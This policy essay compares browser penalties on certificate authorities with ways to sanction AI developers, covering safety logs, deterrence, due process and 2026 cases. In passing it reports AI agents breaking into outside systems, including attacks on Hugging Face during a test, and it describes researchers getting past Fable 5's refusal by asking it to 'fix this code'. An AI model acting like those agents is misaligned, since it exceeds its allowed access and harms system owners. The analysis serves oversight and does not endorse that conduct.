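Chrome checks a certificate whenever someone opens a site, so Google can penalise a CA by changing a list. Nobody makes a comparable check when a customer uses an AI model. The customer's software sends a request to the developer's servers, or to a cloud company that hosts the model, and gets an answer whether or not the developer ran its safety tests.

Browser makers both judged CAs and punished them, but some other systems separate those jobs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks whether states comply with nuclear agreements and mostly refers apparent breaches to other states, chiefly by reporting to the UN Security Council. Similarly, readers of an AI safety log could find a breach but would have to persuade someone else to act on it.

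A certificate log also contains the offending certificate. WoSign's certificate for my.xbniao.com was the breach, and anyone could compare its two dates. An AI safety log would mostly contain the developer's statements about its own work. Under transparency rules that Anthropic has proposed, for example, a company would itself confirm that it had implemented its safety framework before deploying a model. Logging that confirmation would preserve its date and wording but would not verify it. Outsiders could tell if an entry was missing, arrived after the release, or contradicted a later statement. They would have better evidence if an outside evaluator logged its own results.

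Site owners suffered most of the harm from the browser penalties. When Google's March 2017 proposal on Symantec was discussed, a StartCom customer complained that Google had already ruined honest StartCom customers' websites and was about to hurt 30,000 more "innocent bystanders". Another participant replied that they should blame the CA and take their business elsewhere. Customers of AI developers would find that advice harder to follow. A replacement certificate does the same job as the old one, but another developer's model behaves differently, so a company that switched models would have to adjust and retest any product it had built on the first one.

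Customers may also leave before a penalty affects them. In *Trust on the Public Web*, Coclin advised owners of WoSign and StartCom certificates to find new providers because of the uncertainty, although Mozilla still accepted their existing certificates.

Mozilla gave WoSign specific conditions for regaining trust, including new root certificates. One participant in Mozilla's discussion had argued that undiscovered bad certificates might exist under the old roots, so only roots that had always operated under the new audits would be safe. An AI developer can't start afresh like this, because its next model comes from largely the same staff, data and code. But an evaluator can retest a released model, whereas nobody could recover the telephone checks that CrossCert had failed to record. The retest would show what the model can do, though not what the developer knew at release. The certificate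 cases offer little guidance on how to regain trust, since WoSign, StartCom, Symantec and Entrust never did.

### From compulsory logging to full removal

Ayres and Braithwaite's 1992 book *Responsive Regulation* argued for combining persuasion with sanctions in an enforcement pyramid. As *Responsive regulation in practice* (Regulatory Frontlines, 2020) describes the pyramid, a regulator first explains the rules, then uses warning letters or civil penalties, and keeps criminal penalties and the loss of a licence for last.

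The table lists the browser penalties in a similar order. The conditions in the last column are suggestions modelled on what browser makers asked of CAs.

| Browser penalty | Nearest AI counterpart | Who could impose it today | Cost to users | When to lift it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory logging | Log each test report before release | A government buyer or cloud host, by contract; a court | Almost none | After a year without late or missing entries |
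| Outside audit | Evaluators inspect tests and records | European Commission; a court; a buyer or insurer, by contract | Some delay to new models | When evaluators confirm the repairs |
| Rejected auditor | Refuse one evaluator's reports | Anyone who relies on the reports | Delay while another evaluator repeats the work | When the new report is satisfactory |
| Lost mark of higher assurance | Lose approved status | Whoever grants the status, such as a government buyer | Customers who need the status must switch | After a fresh assessment and a set period |
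| Shorter validity | Approve a model for 90 days instead of a year | Government buyer, cloud host or insurer | Less certainty about future access | After several clean renewals |
| Cut-off for new issuance | Accept no new models but keep the old ones | Government buyer or cloud host; a court; the Commission, by request | Customers miss improvements and some repairs | When a new model passes independent tests |
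| Full removal | Withdraw existing models | Government buyer or cloud host; a court; the Commission, by request | Products built on the models stop working | After a new application |

Compulsory logging would be little work for an AI developer, which might make a few dozen entries for each model. StartCom and WoSign, by contrast, were struggling to find a log outside Google that could handle their volume, Markham reported in the replies to Wilson's draft plan. Someone would first have to set up a suitable log for AI developers. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* mentions that people now use logs to reveal tampering with AI models, but proof that a model is unaltered does not show how its developer tested it.

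Whoever orders an audit should also control its scope. Markham recommended that Mozilla keep the right to approve WoSign's security auditor, whereas OpenAI chose the dates that METR and Redwood Research examined. Anyone who rejects an auditor should give a public reason. *Ernst & Young Hong Kong*, an entry by wthayer in Mozilla's public tracker, records that firm's disqualification where other CAs can see it. Few organisations can test the most advanced models, so banning one of these testers could delay several developers.

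The closest equivalent to the EV mark may be a certificate like the one proposed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025). Private bodies, overseen by government, would certify developers that met a heightened standard of care, which would protect them from tort claims (lawsuits for compensation) over customers' misuse of their models. A developer that lost its certificate would presumably lose this protection too, a harsher penalty than losing the company name in the address bar. California's voluntary audits under SB 813 have a similar incentive.

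Google could propose shortening the validity of certificates because they already expire. A model can stay in service indefinitely, so a buyer or host would have to approve it for a limited time. Google wanted a nine-month limit on certificates partly so that any later penalty would disrupt fewer sites. Short approvals would likewise make customers better prepared to switch models.

Cutting off new issuance is hard to apply to AI developers because an AI release has no clear boundary. Ball notes that developers change their models' weights almost weekly. A developer barred from releasing new models could deliver one as an update to an old model, much as WoSign could have put an old date on a new certificate. A host could prevent this by recording a fingerprint of every approved version before the cut-off and refusing to run anything else. That would also block safety fixes, so the host would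 need a quick way to approve them.

Mozilla removed WoSign and StartCom in stages, and announced the last one in *Removing Disabled WoSign and StartCom Certificates from Firefox 58* (2017), ten months after the cut-off. Google added a warning about Symantec certificates to Chrome's developer tools about six months before the browser rejected the first of them. A cloud host could similarly attach a warning to a model's answers before withdrawing the model. Nobody can fully withdraw a model once its developer has published the weights, because anyone may keep a copy.

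A regulator can also order a company to delete a model. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI companies that infringe others' rights in their training data, cites the Everalbum case, in which the FTC ordered this kind of remedy in 2021. The paper argues that deleting only the data would let the company keep the ability it gained from them.

Google's treatment of Symantec roughly followed the pyramid, from compulsory logging in 2015 to staged removal in 2017 and 2018. Google also considered having Chrome show a warning before moving to an error page, but rejected this because visitors would still be sending private information to sites whose certificates Chrome did not trust. Mozilla skipped the lower steps with WoSign because the company had lied, and browsers skipped them with DigiNotar because attackers were already using the false certificates. The pyramid's default of starting with mild measures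 therefore suits carelessness better than deceit or immediate danger.

Whether mild measures work also depends on severe ones being available. Braithwaite writes in *Responsive Regulation*, an account on his website, that a visible capacity to escalate motivates cooperation at the mildest level of enforcement. California's SB 53 provides no penalty more severe than fines, so the Attorney General can escalate only by suing under other laws.

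### Who could refuse an AI developer

One objection to the whole comparison is that no organisation has the power over AI developers that browser makers have over certificate authorities. This is true, but several kinds of organisation have part of that power.

Among regulators, the European Commission comes closest to having the browsers' powers, because it can request a model's withdrawal and fine a provider that refuses. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines a system for the United States in which an agency would have to approve a model before its developer trained it, published its weights or sold access to it. The paper draws on the approval of aircraft, drugs and nuclear plants, and concludes that Congress would have to pass a new law and that the usual procedures might be too slow for AI.

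A government buyer would not need such a law. It could require in its contracts that every model it uses have complete log entries, and stop buying from a developer that does not meet this requirement. This would protect only its own staff and services, and the developer could still sell to everyone else.

A cloud host is the closest technical equivalent to a browser, because it runs the model and can refuse to. But Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, so each would have a conflict of interest in penalising that company. A developer refused by one host could also sell directly or through another, whereas a CA that lost Chrome's trust could not make up for it by keeping Firefox's.

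Insurers could charge a developer more or refuse to cover it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) describes how insurers, credit raters and courts judge nuclear operators by their governance records, which gives operators a financial reason to keep good ones. But an insurer can't take a model off the market, and its influence depends on how much the developer needs insurance.

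These organisations could come closer to a browser maker's power if they all demanded the same log entries, as browser makers share the Baseline Requirements. Agreeing to drop the same developer would be riskier. Ball warns that developers who share safety information directly could run into antitrust law and would need an intermediary. Competing cloud companies that jointly refused a customer would presumably face greater legal difficulty. Each could still independently adopt and apply a public standard.

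A more distant possibility is hardware that blocks forbidden computations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* discusses tamper-proof hardware of this kind, which would both check and enforce compliance, much as a browser does.

### A test recorded 19 days after release

Suppose a developer's safety framework requires it to test whether each model helps with biological weapons, and to log a fingerprint of the test report, before releasing the model. The developer releases a model on 1 March, but the fingerprint reaches the log on 20 March, 19 days late. According to the report, the test ended on 25 February.

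The late log entry does not prove that the test was late. In the WoSign case, the log's receipt was inside the certificate itself. Here the receipt is separate from the report, so it shows only that the report existed by 20 March, and the developer may well have written it in February.

The developer could remove this doubt in future by copying the log's latest root hash into the test records when a test begins. Nobody can know the hash in advance, so the records could not be older than the hash. The hash would then show the earliest date the report could have been written, and the receipt would show the latest.

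Without that hash, investigators would need records that the developer can't alter, such as a cloud company's bill for the computing time or an outside evaluator's emails. They would ask for these in all three cases below, because the log would look the same at first.

**A clerical error.** The bill shows that the test ran in February, but an employee forgot to submit the fingerprint. The developer should publish a correction, explain the cause and add a check that blocks a release until the log has issued its receipt. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that regulators struggle to justify severe penalties for isolated failures, since even a good governance system cannot prevent them all. Customers would notice no change, and the case would close once the check worked.

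The developer made that promise, but its next model also has a late entry. The test may again have been on time, but the developer has now broken a commitment, and broken commitments were Google's main complaint against Entrust. A government buyer or cloud host could order an outside audit of all recent releases and approve the developer's models for only 90 days at a time. If the developer still had not installed the check by the first renewal, the buyer or host could refuse its next model. *Responsive Regulation and Taxation* (Braithwaite, 2007) recommends this kind of escalation when a company makes no genuine effort, and a return to milder measures once it cooperates.

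**A falsified date.** The cloud bill shows that the test began on 10 March, so the developer released the model untested and then lied about it. The developer's other test reports are now in doubt, as WoSign's other certificates were after its backdating. Buyers and hosts should immediately stop accepting new models from the developer and have an independent evaluator retest the released one. They should withdraw it if the results are bad or the developer refuses access. The false statement would itself violate SB 53, and in the EU the Commission could fine the developer for giving it a misleading answer. Anyone who had signed the false report should lose the right to audit. The developer could sell new models again after a waiting period and a clean audit by someone else.

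Much depends on whether investigators can obtain the bill, and California's subpoenas to OpenAI produced little. A buyer or host could avoid this problem by writing access to such records into its contract before anything went wrong.

### When a fine deters

Suppose the developer in the last case earned $100 million by releasing early. If it cares only about money, a fine deters it when the chance of paying the fine, multiplied by its size, exceeds the gain:

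chance × fine > gain

If early release earns a developer $100 million, a $1 million fine cannot deter it, because even a developer certain to be fined would be $99 million better off. For a developer with a turnover of $40 billion, the EU's maximum fine is $1.2 billion, which deters early release only if the chance of being fined exceeds 100 ÷ 1,200, or about 8.3%. The expected fine is $60 million at a 5% chance, so early release is still profitable, and $120 million at a 10% chance, so it loses money.

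Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone notices the late test, and a 30% chance that the Commission then fines the developer. If the average fine is $600 million, half the maximum, the expected cost is 0.5 × 0.3 × $600 million, or $90 million, which is not enough to deter the developer. If a public log raised the chance of someone noticing to 90%, the expected cost would be $162 million. Under these assumptions, a log would make the EU's fine a deterrent, but it could not do the same for California's.

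*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) counts the loss of reputation along with the fine. In its example, a company handling personal data in India can spend 100 million rupees a year on compliance or risk a fine of 2.5 billion and a reputational loss of 1 billion. At a 15% chance of a breach that is detected and punished, breaking the rules costs 525 million rupees on average, so the company complies, as it would at any chance above 2.9%. The paper concludes that the regulator's ability to detect breaches matters more than the size of the fine.

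This conclusion holds only where the penalty is already far larger than the gain. If the California developer expected to lose $500 million in business after being caught, it would have a reason to comply whenever the chance of being caught was above about 20%, and the state's $1 million penalty would add almost nothing to that reason. Reputation may also explain why many American firms obeyed environmental rules in the late 1970s and early 1980s, even though inspections were rare and the expected fines were smaller than the cost of complying.

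Taking away the gain is not enough to deter misconduct, because a developer that must return $100 million when caught, and keeps it otherwise, still profits on average unless it is always caught. *Position* makes the same point about a rule that only requires a company to give back what it took. California's demand that OpenAI surrender any profits from its alleged misconduct would therefore deter others only if combined with a further penalty.

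A hold on new models would be more effective per day. Suppose the $100 million came in evenly over the 19 days, and each day of a hold costs the developer as much as it earned per day by releasing early. If the chance of a hold is one in four, the hold must last more than 76 days to deter early release. The daily amount cancels out, so the required length doesn't depend on the developer's size. In practice the daily loss and gain would differ, because a developer might use the hold to improve its next model.

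Raising the penalty is not always the best way to increase deterrence. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) models applicants who may try to cheat a selection system. In the model, frequent checks with modest penalties deter the same cheats as rare checks with severe ones if the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size is the same. But social welfare is highest with a mix of frequency and severity, rather than with the severest penalty. Honest applicants also face some risk of a penalty, so some don't apply.

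### Penalties and honest logging

A log depends on developers' honesty, which penalties could discourage. A developer that saw California sue OpenAI based partly on OpenAI's own reports might decide to record less.

Published designs for AI logs deal mainly with the integrity of the record:

- *Right to History* (2026) applies Certificate Transparency's structure to AI agents' actions on a computer. It cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed only three kilobytes of proof.
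- *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) records an AI system's policy decisions locally, provides no public log service and avoids claims about legal compliance.
- *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) comes closer to a penalty. In its design, the rules for a later action can demand proof that an earlier action went through the required checks. A cloud host could use the same principle to refuse any model without a receipt for its test report.

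*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes smaller penalties or immunity for developers that discover a violation through systematic auditing, disclose it promptly and correct it, except in serious or bad-faith cases. Browser makers were already doing something similar without a formal rule. For example, Mozilla continued to trust Comodo after Comodo was breached.

Leniency is most useful for incidents that nobody outside the company knows about, such as the break-ins that Anthropic found in its old transcripts. If Anthropic had not reported them, a log would have shown no gap. A missing test, by contrast, would be visible because everyone knows when a model came out. The penalty for a missing entry can therefore be firm without giving the developer a reason to hide the lapse, as long as a late but honest entry is penalized less than no entry.

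Voluntary schemes are more fragile because a developer that feared being penalised for honest mistakes could decline to join, as some honest applicants do in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*. Certification schemes like Ball's offer legal protection to encourage developers to join.

### Due process

Browser makers punished certificate authorities without the hearings and appeals that a court or regulator must usually allow. Private companies are generally free to choose what they trust, and the US Constitution requires due process from government, not from them. A cloud host that refused to serve an AI developer would mainly have to respect its contract with that developer.

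Mozilla nevertheless gave the companies much of what a fair procedure would require. It published the charges against WoSign and Symantec, considered their answers and let them propose remedies. In May 2017 Markham asked anyone who wanted Mozilla to add to Google's plan for Symantec to explain why the addition was "necessary and proportionate". But nothing obliged browser makers to follow such a procedure. Google had opened its March 2017 proposal to public comment as an experiment and warned that urgent cases might not allow time for comment. In 2025 Google penalised Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock without listing the incidents it held against them.

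A cloud host or government buyer could commit in its contracts to publish the charge and the evidence, give the developer a fixed time to reply, and explain its decision. Someone without a financial interest in either party should hear appeals, since a host may be the developer's investor or competitor. If a model poses an urgent danger, the host could suspend it first and hold the hearing within days.

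The Constitution applies when a government agency refuses to approve a model, but Mark and Scher consider the due process risk of an approval system negligible if the law defines what a developer is entitled to and from when. They expect more difficulty with the agency's authority and speed. They think the First Amendment's protection of free speech probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that courts would probably allow an approval system even if it restricted some speech.

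## Whether a large AI developer would be too big to sanction

A regulator, buyer or cloud host that can refuse a developer's models may not dare to if doing so would hurt bystanders more than the offence did, and a developer that knows this can discount the threat. Browser makers had the same problem with Symantec, and dealt with it by giving site owners more time to replace their certificates.

Suppose a developer can earn $100 million by releasing a model before testing it. Losing the right to sell any of its models would cost it $2 billion, but it sees only a 4% chance that officials would impose that penalty, so the expected cost is $80 million, too little to deter the early release. A hold on its new models would cost it only $300 million, but it sees a 50% chance of one, so the expected cost is $150 million, which is enough to deter it.

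Officials decide on a penalty after the offence has done its damage, so the penalty can only prevent future offences. That benefit is uncertain and spread across the public, while customers who lose a service complain the same day.

Officials may hesitate to sanction a large developer because its users have no practical substitute, because the government depends on it, or because its rivals have the same fault and moving customers to them would gain nothing. More time to switch helps users and the government, but it doesn't give them a compliant rival to switch to.

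### How easily businesses change suppliers

Businesses have been changing AI suppliers quickly. According to Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026), based on the payments company's own data, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in April 2026, when 34.4% of US businesses used Anthropic and 32.3% used OpenAI. OpenAI had peaked at 36.8% in December. About 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another supplier. In data from Okta, which manages logins for more than 20,000 organisations, Anthropic passed OpenAI in business accounts in March.

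Anthropic's lead was not secure either. 24tv.ua's *Користувачі масово відмовляються від найкращих продуктів Anthropic на користь дешевих аналогів* reports that OpenAI soon began to catch up through GPT-5.6, which was much cheaper to use than Anthropic's best model. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, said that past trends had suggested Anthropic would take the market, but that the opposite had happened.

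Many customers also pay more than one supplier. According to Ramp, 52% of the businesses that used OpenAI or Anthropic used both. The two companies' adoption rates add up to 66.7%, which counts those businesses twice, so about 44% of all businesses used at least one and about 23% used both. Kharazian, in *Anthropic's breakout month*, put the share paying both at 16% a few months earlier and 8% a year before that.

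These figures overstate how easily one supplier could replace another. Kharazian notes that engineers may prefer one model and the sales team another, leaving neither team with a tested fallback. Knowles (2026), in *Companies spread AI across multiple models amid failures*, reports that 69% of companies in one large dataset ran three or more models, but those models could all come from the same developer. Microsoft's Copilot, the most widely used AI platform in large companies, has relied heavily on OpenAI's models, so a company with both Copilot and ChatGPT may still depend on OpenAI for both.

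### Who could not switch quickly

OpenAI's large number of users does not by itself show that they depend on it. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, about 35% of registered voters in a poll had used ChatGPT in the past week, and 24% had used Google's Gemini. Both had hundreds of millions of monthly users. Someone who uses ChatGPT to draft letters can switch to Gemini the same day, so withdrawing ChatGPT would inconvenience many people without seriously harming most of them.

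Companies that build products on one developer's model have more to lose. On 12 June 2026 Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian IT company, announced that it would give Anthropic's Claude to 50,000 employees and build Claude-based products for banks, healthcare and the public sector, according to Deccan Herald's *AI strategy should not be around single-model dependency*. Forrester's *Total Recall* advises companies to test substitutes in advance, but few companies can list every product they buy that contains a given model.

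In Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), a July survey of business decision makers, 27% of respondents at companies with at least 5,000 employees said their company ran a single main platform. But 36% said their company might replace a main platform within a year, which suggests they thought the change was manageable if they could choose the timing.

Ramp observes that some Google and Microsoft customers are tied to the companies' office software and get AI with it. A buyer could therefore find it harder to drop Google's models than OpenAI's, even though OpenAI is better known for AI.

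Rivals would also need the capacity to take on new customers. A certificate authority can sign another million certificates with little extra equipment, but an AI developer needs more computing power for each additional user. In a survey of large companies by a16z, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, about 56% of AI spending went to OpenAI. Competitors probably could not absorb that much work in a few weeks, even if customers' contracts allowed them to switch.

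### The Defense Department's designation of Anthropic

In 2026 the US Defense Department penalised Anthropic, a supplier it was already using for sensitive work. Anthropic had a $200 million contract and was the first developer to put advanced models on classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The department demanded agreement to "all lawful use", but Anthropic refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

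On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), a procurement law. The department ordered its staff to remove all Anthropic products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in department work. Hegseth also designated Anthropic under a second, narrower law. Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report, says that no US company had been publicly designated a supply-chain risk before and that Anthropic's executives feared losing billions of dollars.

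Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts and got opposite results:

- **California.** A federal judge blocked the designation under the narrower law on 26 March and set it aside on 27 August. That law requires an adversary to engage in sabotage or subversion, which did not describe a company enforcing its contract. The judge also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).
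- **Washington, D.C.** A federal appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the FASCSA designation, and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude, in the law's sense, by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the law did not require bad intent.

The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that Congress meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported on 13 November that Anthropic was contesting the ruling. Defence contractors must still treat the exclusion as binding, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

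The department's dependence on Claude did not protect Anthropic and probably counted against it. The majority accepted the department's worry that a critical defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage". A government that relies on a supplier for weapons may tolerate less uncertainty about that supplier than an ordinary customer would. The department gave itself 180 days to switch, close to the current 200-day limit on website certificates, though it is unclear whether every system had stopped using Claude by the deadline.

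The case is an awkward precedent for safety penalties because the department punished Anthropic for keeping its restrictions, and another developer could conclude that dropping its own would be safer. The penalty also applied only to government work. Ramp recorded that business adoption of Anthropic rose by more than 6% in March, the month of the designation, so private customers in general did not follow the department.

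### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The second interruption affected every customer. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security barred Anthropic from providing either model to foreign nationals without an export licence. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026).

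The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

The government acted on a report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Forrester, citing the security specialist Katie Moussouris, says the researchers asked the model to "fix this code" after it refused to review the code for security problems.

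Anthropic objected that the government's letter contained no specific evidence, and said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that such a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a commercial model. It later reported that several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but others could repeat the test. If the result is right, the suspension did little to hinder attackers, who could have used another model.

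Most businesses coped easily because Fable 5 was three days old, and Forrester judged that few companies had yet built it into their products. This limits what the case can show. Anthropic's older models were unaffected (Fortune, 2026). A medical AI group at Ashoka University in India had planned to test Fable 5 and went back to Claude Opus 4.8, the previous flagship, according to Mint's *Indian AI startups confront new risks after Anthropic pulls Fable 5*. The founder of an Indian legal software company feared that American competitors would regain access before his own team did.

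The same order against a model that thousands of companies had used for a year would have done far more damage. Security teams using Mythos 5 were closer to that level of dependence, because Anthropic considered it better than any other model at finding vulnerabilities. On 26 June, four days before lifting the controls, the government restored access for a group of US organisations. Browser makers had similarly exempted Apple's and Google's own certificate authorities from Symantec's removal.

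Anthropic regained permission to sell Fable 5 after training a new safety classifier, a separate program that screens requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised to give the government early access to powerful new models and to warn it promptly about serious ways to bypass its safeguards.

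The lasting harm to Anthropic is hard to measure. According to 24tv.ua, Fable 5 spread more slowly than earlier flagships had, and its share of spending on Anthropic's tools by businesses in Ramp's data later levelled off at 11%. But Fable 5 was expensive, and many customers chose cheaper models, so the suspension may explain little of this.

The episode proved that the US government could remove a leading model within hours without a new law from Congress, but not that it would keep one off the market for long. When the controls ended, Lutnick said that his department's work with Anthropic would strengthen "America's leadership in AI", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Critics had complained that the suspension gave Chinese developers time to catch up, an argument that would grow stronger the longer a penalty lasted.

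The government's action also affected more people than intended. Google could spare Symantec's newer certificates for a while because logs recorded when they had been issued, but Anthropic had no record that separated foreign users from American ones. Any penalty that depends on who the user is will need such records first, and collecting them would reduce users' privacy.

### When rivals share the fault

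Symantec's customers could move to certificate authorities with better records, but AI customers might not find a supplier with a better record. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported break-ins by their models in 2026, and METR recorded dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. A rule banning any developer whose agents had broken into an outside system could shut down most of the industry at once, so nobody would believe that officials would enforce it.

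Anthropic made this argument about Fable 5, saying that the government's standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if applied to every developer. The company was defending its own product, but its reasoning holds for any fault that all developers share.

Browser makers faced a similar problem, because all certificate authorities make mistakes, and they partly solved it by judging each one largely on its response. An official could compare AI developers in the same way, by how many days each took to warn its victims, whether it searched its old records, and whether it finished promised repairs by the date it gave. Developers that share a fault can still differ widely on these measures.

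The comparison could be misleading, however, if the developer that searched hardest had reported the most incidents. Moving its customers to a rival that had not looked would reward ignorance. Before penalising one developer, an official would have to make all of them search their records for the same period, using the same definition of an incident. Public log entries would make those searches easier to check.

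If every developer falls short, officials can impose a requirement on all of them at once, such as compulsory logging, which would give no rival an advantage. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government moved a little in this direction in June, when it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI complied but said that such oversight "should not become the long-term default".

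If two developers deserve a heavier penalty, a regulator could hold back their new models one after the other, starting with the worse offender, so that customers always have a supplier that is still releasing improvements. The second developer would gain customers while the first was held back, which is unfair to the first but probably better than excusing both or stopping both at once.

### Holding back new models

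Barring a developer's new models while leaving existing ones in service would avoid most of the harm that makes a threat of removal hard to believe. The closest test so far is the Fable 5 suspension, when customers lost the newest model but kept the previous one, and mostly carried on.

The developer would lose more, because AI models go out of date much faster than certificates used to. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, followed by GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and, in late June, GPT-5.6, or about one new version every seven weeks. At that pace, a developer would miss about two releases during a 90-day hold and about four during a 200-day hold.

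In Ramp's figures, OpenAI's share of businesses fell from 36.8% to 32.3% between December and April, a loss of about an eighth, while it was still free to release models. If a hold on releases cost a developer with a turnover of $40 billion the same proportion of its revenue, building up evenly over four months, the developer would lose about $800 million in those months and then nearly $5 billion a year until it won the customers back. The EU's maximum fine for the same company is $1.2 billion. The estimate is crude, since Ramp counts businesses, not their spending, and OpenAI's revenue grew during 2026 despite the lost share.

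A hold on a single developer also weakens the objection about falling behind China, because other American developers would keep releasing models. The objection would have more force if the developer had a capability that no rival could match, as Anthropic claimed for Mythos 5. Officials could then exempt named users, such as defenders of power grids and hospitals, and still block the developer's general sales.

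Customers would be harmed less, but the harm would grow as the old model aged. A cloud host could refuse any change to the model itself and still quickly approve safety fixes that run as separate programs, like Anthropic's new classifier.

A hold on releases would not have prevented the 2026 break-ins, though, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a test. A developer barred from releasing new models could keep training and testing them, perhaps with more computing power. For that sort of offence, the hold would also have to cover risky tests, and an outside evaluator would have to confirm that those tests had stopped.

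The longer a hold lasts, the more it resembles removal, because customers leave as the old model falls behind. Most could leave whenever they chose, but a hospital or a defence contractor might need months to test and approve a substitute. On the first day of the hold, an official could publish its earliest end date and the conditions for lifting it, as Google published its dates for Symantec, so that those customers could start testing another supplier.
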